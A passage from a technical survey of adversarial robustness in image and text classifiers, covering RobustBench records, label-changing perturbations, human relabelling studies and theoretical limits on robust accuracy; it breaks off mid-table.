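RobustBench is a public leaderboard that tests networks with AutoAttack. Its most popular contest uses CIFAR-10 and lets the adversary change each pixel value by up to 8/255, or about 0.031. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, collected the results of all 98 networks in this contest. The most robust had a clean accuracy of 93.6% and an accuracy of 75.28% under AutoAttack. The average across all 98 was 87.49% and 53.44%. (The captions of two charts in the paper put the maximum under attack at 64%, but its text agrees with the figure that the network's developers published.)

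AutoAttack made the best network misclassify about 20% of the images the network had originally classified correctly. This lowered the network's accuracy by 18.3 percentage points, so its worst-case instability is at least 18.3%.

Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues (2024), in *MeanSparse*, set this record by modifying a network that had already gone through adversarial training. They recorded the average of each group of internal signals over the training images, and then made the network replace any signal close to its average with the average itself. This removes many of the small changes that an adversary relies on. They reported records for four RobustBench contests:

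| Data set and permitted change | Previous record | With MeanSparse | Average of all networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, each value by 8/255 | 73.71% | 75.28% | 53.44% |
| CIFAR-10, Euclidean distance 0.5 | 84.97% | 87.28% | 76.36% |
| CIFAR-100, each value by 8/255 | 42.67% | 44.78% | 32.12% |
| ImageNet, each value by 4/255 | 59.56% | 62.12% | 46.69% |

The averages come from Bunzel, whose collection contains no network published after 2024. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) instead ranks a network by Bartoldson and colleagues first on CIFAR-10. That network has the same design as the record holder, WideResNet-94-16, so it may well be the record holder's unmodified version.

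There is some reason to be cautious about MeanSparse's gain of 1.57 percentage points. The modified network replaces a range of signals with one value, so small changes within that range don't affect the output. Attacks such as PGD choose each step by calculating how small changes affect the output, so they have less information to use. Earlier defences that hid this information looked strong until attackers found a way around them. Zhang, Xing and colleagues list four whose accuracy on CIFAR-10 then fell to between 0% and 9%. The risk that the gain is overstated is smaller here because AutoAttack includes Square Attack, which doesn't need this information. Still, an attack that replaces the flat range with a smooth approximation would be a better test.

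All these figures are upper limits. RobustBench records no certified accuracy, so its results alone don't show how far the best network's true robust accuracy is below 75.28%. Certified accuracy from smoothing is hard to compare with this figure because smoothing certificates usually use Euclidean distance. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, and changing each by 8/255 moves the image a Euclidean distance of 1.74, so a certificate would need at least that radius to cover every change the contest permits. With 100,000 votes, that radius requires a σ of at least 0.46, which is very heavy noise for pixel values between 0 and 1.

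### When the adversary can change the true label

None of the bounds on robust accuracy so far involve slack, because they compare every prediction with the original label. To judge whether f is right about the perturbed image itself, we need to know how often an adversary could change the true label. The worst-case slack ε_r is the share of inputs x within r of the true class boundary, meaning that Y(x') ≠ Y(x) for some x' in B_r(x). With two classes, this is the margin rate of Chowdhury and Urner.

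Let β_r be the share of inputs for which f(x') = Y(x') at every x' in the ball. If f is correct on x, and neither its prediction nor the true label changes anywhere in the ball, then f is right about every x' in it. An input can fail only if f was wrong on x, the prediction changes somewhere, or the label changes somewhere. Adding up the three shares gives

β_r ≥ α − δ_r − ε_r.

This bound has the same form as the one for random noise, but all three terms now count inputs rather than pairs of x and x'. A tester who knows the robust accuracy α_r can get a tighter bound. The two ways of scoring agree on any input whose label is constant throughout the ball, so β_r and α_r differ by at most ε_r. If 2% of CIFAR-10 images were within 8/255 of a true class boundary, the network with 75.28% accuracy under AutoAttack would have a β_r of at most 77.28%.

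The worst-case slack can be much larger than the average slack. Suppose inputs are spread uniformly between 0 and 1, the true label changes at 0.5, and r = 0.1. An adversary can change the label of any input between 0.4 and 0.6, so ε_r = 0.20. If random noise instead moves each input by an amount drawn uniformly from −0.1 to 0.1, the chance of crossing the boundary falls linearly from 50% for an input at 0.5 to zero at 0.4 and 0.6. The chance averages 25% over that range, which contains a fifth of the inputs, so the noise changes 5% of all labels.

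The gap between adversarial and random perturbations widens as the number of pixels grows. Suppose each input has 784 values, as an MNIST image does, and the label depends only on whether the first value is above 0.5. An adversary with a Euclidean radius of 0.1 can still change 20% of labels by moving only the first value. Noise drawn uniformly from the same ball is spread over all 784 values, so it typically moves the first by less than 0.004 and changes only about 0.28% of labels. A tester who has people label randomly perturbed images and finds almost no changes therefore learns little about ε_r.

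As with random noise, the bound is too pessimistic for a perfect classifier. In the single-value example, a classifier with its boundary at exactly 0.5 has α = 1 and δ_r = ε_r = 0.20. The bound guarantees 0.60, although β_r is 1. Counting instability only for inputs whose true label is constant throughout the ball raises the guarantee to 0.80. Robust accuracy is also 0.80, because it counts an input as an error when the classifier's prediction correctly changes with the true label across the boundary.

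### How far apart are the classes?

Nobody can measure ε_r directly, since that would require the true label of every point in every ball, but we can measure how far apart examples of different classes are. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (Yang, Rashtchian et al., 2020) defines a distribution as r-separated if any two inputs from different classes are at least 2r apart.

For the usual distances between images, zero worst-case slack requires r-separation. If a 7 and a 1 were less than 2r apart, the image halfway between them would be within r of both. That image has only one true label, so at least one of the two digits would have a different label and count towards ε_r.

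Separation alone doesn't imply zero slack, because it concerns only the inputs that the distribution can produce, and perturbed images are usually not among them. Two classes could be far apart, yet some 7s could still be within r of the point where people start seeing a 1. Separation implies zero slack only if we also assume that every perturbed image within r of a real one belongs to the same class as the real one. People disagree with this assumption for some permitted perturbations of MNIST digits.

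But if robust accuracy uses the original label, separation guarantees that a perfect score is possible. Yang and colleagues prove this with a classifier that assigns each image to the class containing the nearest possible input. Suppose an adversary moves a 7 by less than r. The new image is less than r from the class of 7s. Every input from another class was at least 2r from the original 7, so it is more than r from the new image, and the classifier outputs 7.

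They then measured the distances in four image data sets. The distance between two images here is the largest difference in any one pixel value, on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Data set | Smallest distance from a test image to a training image of another class | Smallest distance between training images of different classes | Twice the usual attack radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.224 | 0.180 | 0.010 |
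| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.110 | 0.094 | 0.062 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.220 | 0.212 | 0.062 |
| MNIST | 0.812 | 0.737 | 0.2 |

Every distance is more than twice the attack radius. For SVHN and Restricted ImageNet, this is true only after removing a few images, mostly duplicates with conflicting labels. Yang and colleagues removed three of the 73,257 images in SVHN. A larger radius reduces the margin. Zhang, Xing and colleagues attacked MNIST with a radius of 0.3, and twice that is 0.6, which is much closer to the MNIST distance of 0.737.

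Other kinds of data can be less well separated. *Connecting Interpretability and Robustness in Decision Trees through Separation* (2021) tested 13 data sets and found that five contained examples with very similar features but different labels. In the worst of the five, separating the classes meant removing 32% of the examples. Most of the five had features with only two possible values, which makes near-identical examples more likely.

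A finite sample can look separated when the whole distribution is not. In the example with inputs between 0 and 1, the two classes touch at 0.5, so the distribution is not r-separated for any positive r. But if we draw only ten inputs, there is a 38% chance that the nearest inputs on either side of 0.5 are at least 0.2 apart. The sample then looks 0.1-separated, although 20% of all inputs are within 0.1 of the boundary. With 1,000 inputs, the gap would typically be about 0.002. Each image has thousands of values rather than one, so even 60,000 images cover the space of possible images thinly. The closest pair from different classes in a data set may therefore be much further apart than the closest such pair that could occur.

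Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their measurements don't prove anything about the whole distribution, but they argue that images close to another class must be rare because none appeared in the test sets. In CIFAR-10, none of the 10,000 test images is within 0.062 (twice the attack radius) of a training image from another class, so with 95% confidence, at most 0.03% of new images from the same source would be. This bound only covers closeness to images in the training set. A new photograph of a cat could be far from every training photograph of a dog and still be close to some other possible photograph of a dog.

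The same limitation affects the classifier in the proof, which needs the distance to every possible input of each class. When only a training set is available, the natural substitute is the distance to the nearest training image, which can give the wrong class even for a clean image. The proof therefore shows that a perfectly robust classifier exists if the classes are separated, but not how to learn one from examples.

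## Do the perturbations used in tests keep the label?

The worst-case slack ε_r is the share of inputs whose true label an adversary could change within the permitted radius r. Estimating it requires altering images within that radius and asking people what they see.

### Redrawing digits within the radius

Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, looked for altered MNIST digits that people read differently from the originals but the classifier labels as before. They called such an image an invariance-based adversarial example. An ordinary attack is meant to do the reverse, changing the classifier's answer without changing how people read the image.

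Their program starts with a test digit, say an 8. It shifts, rotates and resizes training digits of other classes by amounts that should not change which digit they show, and picks the one closest to the 8, perhaps a 3. It then moves each pixel's value in the 8 towards its value in the 3 by at most r.

Most MNIST pixels are almost black (0) or almost white (1), so a radius of 0.4 allows large changes. A perturbation of this size can fade an existing stroke from 1 to 0.6 and add a new one at 0.4, leaving the two almost equally bright. A radius of 0.5 would be enough to turn the whole image uniform grey.

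The team ran the program on 100 random test digits for each type of perturbation. One team member also altered 50 test digits by hand, using an image editor that enforced the limit. Forty people then classified 100 digits each, half of them unaltered. A label counted as changed only if at least 70% of the evaluators chose the same new digit.

| Permitted change | Labels changed by the program | Labels changed by hand |
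|---|---|---|
| Each pixel by 0.3 | 21% | 26% |
| Each pixel by 0.4 | 37% | 88% |
| A few pixels by any amount (26 on average when it worked) | 55% | not reported |

(For the last row, the paper reports 55 changed labels, 34 kept labels and 18 images without agreement. These add up to 107, so at least one of the counts must be wrong.)

Carelessness by the evaluators can't explain these figures, because all of them agreed on 98 of the 100 unaltered digits and more than 90% agreed on the other two.

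The percentages are lower limits on ε_r, since a failed attempt doesn't prove that nobody could change the label. At a radius of 0.4, the program failed on 63 of its 100 digits, while a person with an editor failed on only 6 of 50. The 70% rule also lowers the figures. Y(x) is the most probable class, so a digit that 60% of people now read as a 3 has changed its label, but the study doesn't count it. But the samples are small, and with 44 changes in 50 attempts, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 76% to 95%.

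The result at 0.3 matters more in practice because 0.3 is a common radius for tests on MNIST. A person could change the true label of about a quarter of the images at this radius, even though Yang and colleagues found that the closest MNIST training images from different classes are more than twice that distance apart.

*Exploiting Excessive Invariance Caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2019) reports the same figures of 55% and 21%. It is an earlier version of the same study by the same five people, so it isn't a replication.

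### A proof of stability can be a proof of error

Tramèr and colleagues also tested a network with a certified accuracy of 87% at a radius of 0.4. The network's output matched the original label on 96% of the program's 100 images for that radius, but matched the evaluators' label on only 63%. (The paper's introduction gives 60%.) On the 50 digits altered by hand, it matched the evaluators' label on 12%, about what random guessing would achieve.

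The bound with slack gives no protection here. Robust accuracy α_r is at least 0.87 and the estimate of the slack ε_r is at least 0.88. The guaranteed share of inputs on which the network is right about every permitted image is then

α_r − ε_r = 0.87 − 0.88 = −0.01.

We can also use the certificate to put an upper bound on that share. If the network provably keeps the original label on 87% of digits, and an adversary can change the true label of 88%, then both are true of at least 75% of digits. For each of these, some permitted image shows a different digit, but the network provably outputs the old label. The network can therefore be right about every permitted image for at most 25% of digits. If the adversary could change the true label of only 76% of digits, the lower end of the confidence interval, the bound would be 37%.

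The certificate itself is mathematically correct, but it guarantees corrupted-instance accuracy, not that the network is right about the digit people see.

Training networks for stability made them disagree with people more often. On the digits whose label the program had changed at a radius of 0.3, an ordinary network agreed with the evaluators 33% of the time, and a network adversarially trained at that radius never agreed with them. For changes at 0.4, the figures were 51% and 16%. Tramèr and colleagues also trained networks at radii from 0 to 0.4 and found that agreement with people fell as the training radius grew.

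This side effect extends beyond the training radius, although the protection doesn't. A network trained at 0.2 had an accuracy of only 6% under attack at 0.3, yet it was also worse than an ordinary network at correctly classifying inputs after changes of 0.3 that altered the true label.

A simple classifier from Jacobsen and colleagues shows how this can happen. It first rounds every pixel to 0 or 1. If the pixels of the original digit are all 0 or 1, no change smaller than 0.5 has any effect, so the classifier is perfectly stable at a radius of 0.4. The rounding also removes the new strokes that people see.

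This much stability doesn't lower accuracy on the ordinary test set, and Tramèr and colleagues use an artificial example to explain why. The true label is the sign of one feature, which is always +½ or −½. A second feature is +1 or −1 and is almost unrelated to the label in general, but in the cleaned-up data used for training and testing, it nearly always has the same sign as the first. A classifier that uses only the second feature is almost perfect on the test set and keeps its prediction under any change smaller than 1, but a change just over ½ can flip the first feature's sign and so the true label. At a radius of 0.99, the classifier's robust accuracy is close to 100%, although an adversary can make it wrong about any input.

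They suspect that MNIST contains such features, because its digits are centred and straightened. For example, the number of bright pixels is a fairly good clue that an MNIST digit is an 8, but it would be a poor clue for handwriting in general.

### Why no single radius works

Suppose the smallest change that turns a particular 7 into another digit has size r*. Shifting the whole 7 a few pixels to the left may be a larger change, measured pixel by pixel, but leaves it a 7. If the test radius is below r*, the test leaves out the shifted 7, so a classifier can pass and still misread it. If the radius is above r*, the test includes an image that has become another digit, and a classifier can pass only by calling that image a 7.

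The problem gets worse with many images because r* differs between them. For example, at a perturbation size of 0.3, a person who tried to change MNIST digits succeeded on about a quarter of them.

Photographs have the same problem, as the altered pictures of a rose hip showed. Tramèr and colleagues expect it in any collection of photographs with small objects, because covering a small object changes few pixels. They replaced a goldfinch with a pineapple in a photograph, and random noise of the same size as that change was invisible.

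A better distance might seem to be the solution. Tramèr and colleagues call a distance aligned with human labels if, for every input x, all inputs of the same class are closer to x than any input of another class. They prove that constructing such a distance is as hard as constructing a perfect classifier. The proof has two directions:

1. Suppose we have an aligned distance. We store one labelled example of each class and give a new input the label of the nearest example. The example from the input's own class is always the nearest, so this classifier never makes a mistake.
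2. Suppose we have a perfect classifier. We define the distance between two inputs as 0 if it puts them in the same class and 1 otherwise. This distance is aligned.

The definition is stricter than a stability test requires, though. The test only requires a set of changes around each image that keep its label. It doesn't require every 7 to be closer to x than every 1. A tester can always get such a set by making it very small, but it is hard to include large changes that also keep the label. The proof shows that a perfect set is impossible, but a set could still be better than a ball.

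### Attacked photographs

On CIFAR-10, the usual radius is 8/255, which is far less than 0.3. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) found that perturbations within this radius sometimes change what people see, although many researchers had assumed they never do.

They began with a different question, whether larger networks and more training images would eventually make networks fully robust. They trained eight sizes of network, with 6 to 316 million parameters, on up to 100 million computer-generated images, and fitted a formula to the results:

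loss = A/N^a + B/D^b + E.

The loss measures how badly the network's probabilities fit the labels, with and without an attack. N is the number of parameters and D the number of training images. As N and D grow, the first two terms shrink towards zero and only E remains. For perfect training images, the fit gives E = 0.48. To convert loss to accuracy, they fitted a straight line to their trained networks:

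accuracy under attack = 1.2575 − 0.7496 × loss.

A loss of 0.48 corresponds to an accuracy of 89.8%, which is the plateau "near 90%" in their paper. Their best network reached 73.71% under AutoAttack, with a clean accuracy of 93.68%. They estimate that reaching the plateau would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, whereas their best network took a little over 10²¹.

The plateau is an extrapolation that depends on the formula. A second formula they tried gives E = 0.52, which puts the plateau at 86.8% by the same conversion. The extrapolation also assumes that the straight line holds at losses lower than any network has reached. A loss that stays above zero doesn't by itself imply mistakes, because a network can be right every time without being certain.

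Bartoldson and colleagues tested whether people also misclassify attacked images. They used the 2,629 of 10,000 test images that their best network misclassified under AutoAttack. Three members of the research team and GPT-4 assigned each attacked image to one of the ten classes and rated their confidence as low or high. The three people then did the same for the clean versions.

On average, the people classified about 64% of the attacked images they were shown correctly. If they had also classified all the other 7,371 images correctly, their accuracy on the whole attacked test set would be 90.46%. Bartoldson and colleagues note that this is close to the plateau and attribute the remaining error of about 10% to images that no longer fit their label.

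Their own data suggest a lower figure. Accuracy on the attacked images was "25% lower" than on the clean versions, which implies that people also misread 11% to 15% of the clean versions, depending on whether "25%" means percentage points or a relative drop. Those clean images make up 3% to 4% of the whole test set, so the attack would account for only about 6 of the 9.5 percentage points of human error.

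They also classified the images one by one. An attacked image counted as valid if at least two of the four judges labelled it correctly, or if one person did so with high confidence. This left 727 invalid images, or 7.3% of the test set. In 39% of these, the network and most of the people agreed on the same wrong class. The rest showed no clear object.

| What counts as a changed label | Share of the 10,000 test images |
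|---|---|
| Average human error on attacked images | 9.5% |
| The same, without errors that people also made on clean images | about 6% |
| Images judged invalid | 7.3% |
| Images that most people and the network put in the same wrong class | about 2.8% |

Only the last row is clear evidence that Y(x') differs from Y(x). An image with no clear object may still look more like a horse than anything else, in which case its most probable class hasn't changed. But even if 2.8% is right for these attacked images, ε_r could be much higher, because AutoAttack searches for images that fool a network, not for images that people would put in a different class. Nobody has checked the 7,371 images that the network classified correctly, and some of those may have changed class too.

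If we score the 2.8% by what people now see, the network's answers on them are correct and its accuracy on the attacked images rises from 73.7% to about 76.5%. Bartoldson and colleagues instead propose removing all 727 invalid images from the test, which raises the score to 79.49%. This correction is one-sided, because they looked for invalid images only among the network's failures. If the attack made a horse look like a dog to people and the network still output "horse", the image stays in the test and counts as a success.

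The study has other limits. All three people belonged to the team and knew that every image in the first round had fooled the network. The images came from an attack on a single network. Bartoldson and colleagues cite earlier findings that attacks on robust networks fool people more often than attacks on ordinary ones. A weak network fails after changes that people hardly notice, while a strong one may fail only once the image begins to look like another class. The share of invalid images in such tests may therefore rise as networks improve, even if the radius and ε_r stay the same.

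The later evidence is limited. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (2025) also disputes the assumption that changes of 8/255 never affect the perceived class. It describes a lecture at EPFL, a Swiss university, where the audience saw two attacked images with a short list of classes and chose the same wrong classes as the model. Two selected images show that this can happen, but not how often. Bartoldson and colleagues put some of their images in an online quiz so that others could add to their estimate.

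Larger changes have a stronger effect on people's judgments. Tramèr and colleagues cite a 2018 study in which changes of 25/255, about three times the usual radius, reliably fooled people on CIFAR-10.

### Random corruptions

Random corruptions aren't designed to make an image look like another class, so they mostly make images harder to recognise. In *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*, Geirhos, Temme and colleagues (2018) compared people with neural networks on twelve kinds of image distortion. People did better on nearly all of them, but their accuracy also dropped as the distortions became stronger. Networks trained on one particular distortion did better than people on that distortion. Such a network can recover the original labels of images in which people no longer recognise the object, so its high accuracy doesn't show that people would still give those labels.

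The severity at which people start to fail also depends on the images, as Hu and colleagues found for simulated frost. A tester therefore can't apply a slack measured on one collection of images to another.

For some milder changes, the slack appears to be small. *CNS-Bench* (2025) uses an image generator to add gradual changes such as snow or a cartoon style. Two people checked each of 300 random images from the finished benchmark, and 3 did not show the right class, a rate of 1% with a 95% upper limit of about 2.6%. This rate may overstate the slack, because the generator can draw the wrong object even before it adds a change. At the strongest setting, people could clearly identify the change in 84% of images, so the changes were not all faint.

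### How reliable are the judges?

People sometimes mislabel unperturbed images too, so a mismatch between a person's answer and the original label doesn't prove that the perturbation changed the label. *Robust Testing for Deep Learning using Human Label Noise* (2024) describes a version of CIFAR-10 in which online workers relabelled the clean training images. When each image gets one randomly chosen worker's label, 17% to 18% of the labels are wrong.

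A tester who collects one such answer per perturbed image and counts every mismatch as a label change could therefore report a slack of 0.17 for a perturbation that does nothing. With a clean accuracy of 0.90 and an instability of 0.05, the guarantee would fall from 0.85 to 0.68 even though no true label changed. The tester can avoid this by collecting several answers per image, as Tramèr and colleagues did, and by having people judge the clean versions too.

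A language model that can read images costs less than a group of people but may judge them less accurately. GPT-4 was right about only 44% of Bartoldson's 2,629 attacked images, compared with 64% for the average person. A tester who relied on GPT-4 alone would conclude that 1,469 images no longer fit their label, while the average person misread about 950. Newer models may do better, but a tester would have to compare them with people on the same perturbed images, because a model's mistakes become errors in the estimate of ε.

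### Attacks on text

Changing one word can reverse the meaning of a sentence, so text has no obvious equivalent of a slight change in an image's brightness. Many attacks replace words with near-synonyms and use a program to check that the new sentence is similar enough to the original.

*Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland et al., 2020) examined two leading word-replacement attacks. The replacements often changed the meaning, and 38% introduced grammatical errors. When the researchers tightened the similarity limits until people judged that the meaning was preserved, the attacks' success rate fell by more than 70 percentage points. The stricter limits may have caused some of this drop by also excluding replacements that preserved the meaning, but the result shows that measured instability depends strongly on which changes a tester permits.

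The benchmark *Adversarial GLUE* (AdvGLUE; Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2021) applied 14 attack methods to standard language tasks. About 90% of the resulting examples either changed the meaning or misled human annotators as well, and the benchmark keeps only examples that passed a human check. In *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023) surveyed 378 people about texts from word-replacement attacks and concluded that the attacks are impractical wherever people read the text.

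The 90% figure is a share of the examples that the attacks produced, whereas ε is a share of all inputs. If an attack produces an example for 40% of sentences and 90% of those examples are invalid, then 36% of all sentences are affected. That would still reduce a robust accuracy of 0.60 to a guarantee of 0.24. Counting unclear sentences as changed labels also makes the estimate of ε too high, as with the unclear photographs.

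### Training on outdated labels

Adversarial training keeps the original labels, so a network learns from a wrong label whenever the attack has changed what the image shows. In an example from Bartoldson and colleagues, the weaker attack used during training turned an image of a horse into one that people could take for either a horse or a dog.

Dong and colleagues treat this as label noise, the usual term for wrong labels in training data. They prove a lower limit on it for an idealised attack that uses the true probabilities of the classes. Leaving out a term for sampling error, the share of wrong labels is at least

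(r/2)(1 − q)(m/L) − (r²/4)M.

Here q is the average probability that a clean image belongs to its assigned class, L limits how fast that probability changes with the image, and m and M are the smallest and largest curvature of the probability within the ball. When the radius r is small, the limit grows with r and with the ambiguity of the clean images. If the clean images are completely unambiguous, q is 1 and the limit is negative, which makes it uninformative.

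Dong and colleagues use label noise to explain why accuracy under attack often peaks during adversarial training and then falls. On their account, the network first learns the general pattern and later memorises the wrong labels. As a remedy, they tested having an adversarially trained network estimate the class probabilities of each attacked image, then training a new network on a mixture of these probabilities and the original label.

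| Labels for attacked CIFAR-10 images | Best accuracy under attack | Accuracy at the end of training |
|---|---|---|
| Original labels | 47.35% | 41.42% |
| Mixture with fixed settings | 48.76% | 46.33% |
| Mixture with automatically chosen settings | 49.05% | 48.80% |

The remedy almost eliminates the drop, as the explanation predicts. But mixed labels also keep a network from becoming overconfident, which can reduce memorisation even when every original label is right, so the experiment doesn't establish how many labels were wrong.

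In *On the Effect of Adversarial Training Against Invariance-based Adversarial Examples*, Rauter, Nocker and colleagues (2023) made 500 altered digits with the program of Tramèr and colleagues and had ten people relabel them. They then trained a network with 99.9% clean accuracy further on these digits. Its clean accuracy fell to 7.9% when they used the program's labels, but only to 95.0% when they used the label that most people chose. The effect is extreme because this extra training used only the altered digits, but the images were the same in both cases, so the labels must account for the difference.

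Rauter and colleagues also mixed the relabelled digits into ordinary adversarial training. The last column below gives agreement with human labels on the digits that Tramèr's team altered by hand.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack, radius 0.3 | Agreement with people on altered digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 99.9% | 0.0% | 80.0% |
| Adversarial | 96.2% | 88.9% | 57.9% |
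| Adversarial, with 500 relabelled digits | 96.0% | 79.0% | 71.0% |

The first two rows confirm, with a new network, that adversarial training makes a classifier less sensitive to real changes. With the relabelled digits, the classifier regained more than half of the lost agreement, but its score under attack fell by ten percentage points. Part of that drop may not be a real loss, because the score is based on the original labels, and some of the attacked digits may no longer fit them.

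### Perturbation sets that exclude label changes

Another approach is to change which perturbations a test permits. Muthukumar and colleagues replace the ball with a set that depends on the image. For each image x, they store 50 training images from every other class. The threat of a perturbation v is the largest value, over all stored images z, of

2⟨v, z − x⟩ / ‖z − x‖²,

or zero if all these values are negative. The angle brackets denote the inner product, which measures how far v points in the direction of z. Moving x all the way to z has a threat of at least 2. A perturbation is permitted if its threat is at most 1, meaning that it goes no more than halfway towards any stored image.

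If we knew the true boundaries between the classes, we could replace half the distance to a stored image with the distance to the boundary in each direction. Muthukumar and colleagues prove that the true label function Y would then be perfectly stable under every permitted perturbation, so requiring stability would no longer conflict with accuracy. But we would need to know Y, as we would for the aligned distance of Tramèr and colleagues.

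A test of the practical version used 5,000 ImageNet photographs with 150 corruptions (30 types at five levels of severity). The examples of harmful perturbations were differences between two photographs of different classes. The permitted set included most of the corruptions and excluded the harmful perturbations. No ball could do both. The set also excluded some severe weather effects that hide most of the picture.

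This test is fairly easy, because replacing one photograph with another is a far more drastic change than redrawing a stroke. Also, nobody asked people whether the corruptions had kept the labels. The halfway rule can fail for the digits of Tramèr and colleagues. If every pixel is 0 or 1, their program at a radius of 0.4 moves the image 40% of the way to its target. If the target is one of the stored images, the move has a threat of 0.8 in that direction. The rule permits the move unless its threat is above 1 in some other direction, yet such moves changed 37% of the labels.

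Muthukumar and colleagues also retested six ImageNet networks from RobustBench, with changes to each pixel value limited to 16/255. When they allowed only perturbations that also passed the new rule, accuracy under attack rose from 25% to 32% for the best network and from 4% to 17% for another, XCiT-L12. They generated ordinary AutoAttack perturbations and then adjusted them to pass the rule, but did not search for the most damaging perturbations that pass it. An attack designed for the rule would probably find more failures, so some of the improvement may come from the weaker attack rather than from excluding perturbations that change the label.

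## What limits the accuracy any classifier can reach on perturbed data?

Suppose every image is a single pixel. Every 7 has the value 0, every 1 has the value 1, and the two digits are equally common. An adversary with a radius of 0.4 can raise a 7 to at most 0.4 and lower a 1 to at least 0.6, so a classifier that switches from 7 to 1 at 0.5 is always right. With a radius of 0.6, the adversary can change both digits to 0.5. Whatever the classifier outputs there, it is wrong about one of them, so no classifier can exceed 50% robust accuracy. If 70% of the images were 7s, the limit would be 70%, which a classifier could reach by always outputting 7.

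Random noise of the same size does much less damage. If it moves each value by an amount drawn uniformly from −0.6 to 0.6, a sixth of the noisy 7s and a sixth of the noisy 1s land between 0.4 and 0.6, where no classifier can tell them apart. The best classifier misclassifies half of these, so its corrupted-instance accuracy is 11/12, or about 92%.

Both limits exist because the classifier has to recover the original label. Under error-region scoring, the value 0.5 has one true label, and a classifier equal to Y predicts it correctly.

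### Pairing up the two classes

*Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport* (Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal, 2019) extends the two-point argument to any two equally common classes, such as images of 7s and 1s. A 7 and a 1 are adversarially indistinguishable if an adversary could turn both into the same image, in which case no classifier can be correct on both under attack. Suppose every 7 is paired with a 1 so that as many pairs as possible are indistinguishable. If a share m of the pairs are indistinguishable, each of those pairs contains at least one error, so the robust accuracy of any classifier is at most 1 − m/2.

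Optimal transport is the mathematics of moving one distribution onto another with the smallest average penalty. Here, the penalty for moving a 7 onto a 1 is 0 if the two are indistinguishable and 1 otherwise, so the smallest average penalty is 1 − m. Bhagoji and colleagues prove that some classifier reaches the limit. That classifier may be far more complicated than any real network, so a restricted type of classifier may fall short.

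For example, suppose there are four 7s and four 1s, and one unusual 1 is indistinguishable from three of the 7s. These four images are too close to the other class for r-separation. But the unusual 1 can belong to only one pair, so m is 1/4 and the limit is 87.5%. A classifier reaches this limit by misclassifying the unusual 1 and getting the other seven images right. A few unusual images can therefore break r-separation without lowering the limit much.

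For two normal distributions with the same standard deviation σ in every direction, the limit has a simple formula. The adversary's best strategy is to shift every input by the Euclidean distance r towards the other class, which has the same effect as moving the class averages closer together. If the averages are 2D apart, the lowest possible robust error is

Φ(−(D − r)/σ).

With averages four standard deviations apart, the lowest possible error rate is 2.3% without an adversary, and it rises to 15.9% if r is one standard deviation and 50% if r is two. The best classifier puts its boundary halfway between the averages in each case, so in this example preparing for the attack doesn't reduce accuracy on clean data.

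At a radius of two standard deviations, a classifier that always outputs the same class is also among the best. This affects training, because most training programs minimise a convex loss, a smooth stand-in for the number of errors. *Adversarial Consistency and the Uniqueness of the Adversarial Bayes Classifier* (Frank, 2024) proves that, for data with a smooth distribution, minimising such a loss under attack is guaranteed to lead to the lowest robust error only if the best classifier is essentially unique. For two normal distributions on a line, that requires the radius r to be less than half the distance between the averages. At larger radii, training may not even reach the 50% limit.

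### A ceiling from uncertain labels

An image's label can be uncertain even without perturbation. For example, a photograph of an animal from behind might show a cat or a dog. The Bayes error is the lowest error rate any classifier can achieve on such data. It is the probability that an input's label is not the most probable class for that input, averaged over all inputs.

Zhang and Sun (2024), in *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors*, use this idea to calculate a ceiling on robust accuracy:

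1. They spread each input's label evenly over the ball around it. This produces a blurred distribution, in which points between two classes receive labels from both. They prove that its Bayes error is at least as high as the original one.
2. They give each point of the blurred distribution its most probable class and spread these labels over balls again. If a point then has labels from more than one class, it is near a boundary, and they count it as an error.
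3. For every other point, they count the probability that its label in the blurred distribution is not the most probable class.
4. They average these errors over the blurred distribution and subtract the result from 1.

The calculation needs the distribution of each class. For Moons, an artificial data set of two noisy half-circles, a formula gives it exactly. For FashionMNIST (small pictures of clothes) and CIFAR-10, they use kernel density estimation, which places a small bump of probability on each example and averages the bumps. They then trained a network for certified accuracy on each data set:

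| Data set | Largest change to any value | Calculated ceiling | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moons | 0.15 | 85.72% | 84.24% |
| FashionMNIST | 0.1 | about 75% | 73.78% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | 67.49% | 60.12% |

The best certified accuracy that Zhang and Sun cite for CIFAR-10 at this radius rose from 53.89% in 2017 to 62.84% in 2023, which would leave it only about five points below the ceiling. They conclude that the ceiling helps explain the slow progress.

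However, the formula does not give a valid upper limit. If the 7s are at 0 and the 1s at 1, with a radius of 0.4, the first spreading puts the 7s between −0.4 and 0.4 and the 1s between 0.6 and 1.4. The second extends the label 7 up to 0.8 and the label 1 down to 0.2, so every point between 0.2 and 0.8 counts as an error. These points make up a quarter of the blurred distribution, so the formula gives a ceiling of 75%. But a classifier that switches from 7 to 1 at 0.5 has a robust accuracy of 100%.

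The formula mistakenly applies the perturbation twice. It first moves the input by up to r and then requires a stable prediction within r of the new position. In this example, it gives a ceiling of 100% only if the two points are at least 3r apart, although any distance over 2r is enough.

The first step alone gives a valid limit. Robust accuracy can't exceed accuracy under uniform noise from the same ball, which can't exceed one minus the Bayes error of the blurred distribution. For Moons, blurring raises the Bayes error from 8.54% to 9.24%, so the valid limit is 90.76%, and the certified network is 6.5 points below it instead of 1.5. For Chan, another artificial data set with two features, the same reasoning gives a limit of 90.34% for the estimated distribution, while the certified accuracy was 32.35%.

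### How much depends on the density estimate?

For real images, even a valid formula would only be as good as the estimated distribution. Suppose we don't know that all 7s are at 0 and all 1s at 1, and we estimate the two classes by placing a normal distribution on each example. We then have to choose its standard deviation, called the bandwidth. The formula for normal distributions gives the lowest possible error for each choice:

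| Bandwidth | Lowest clean error | Lowest robust error, radius 0.2 |
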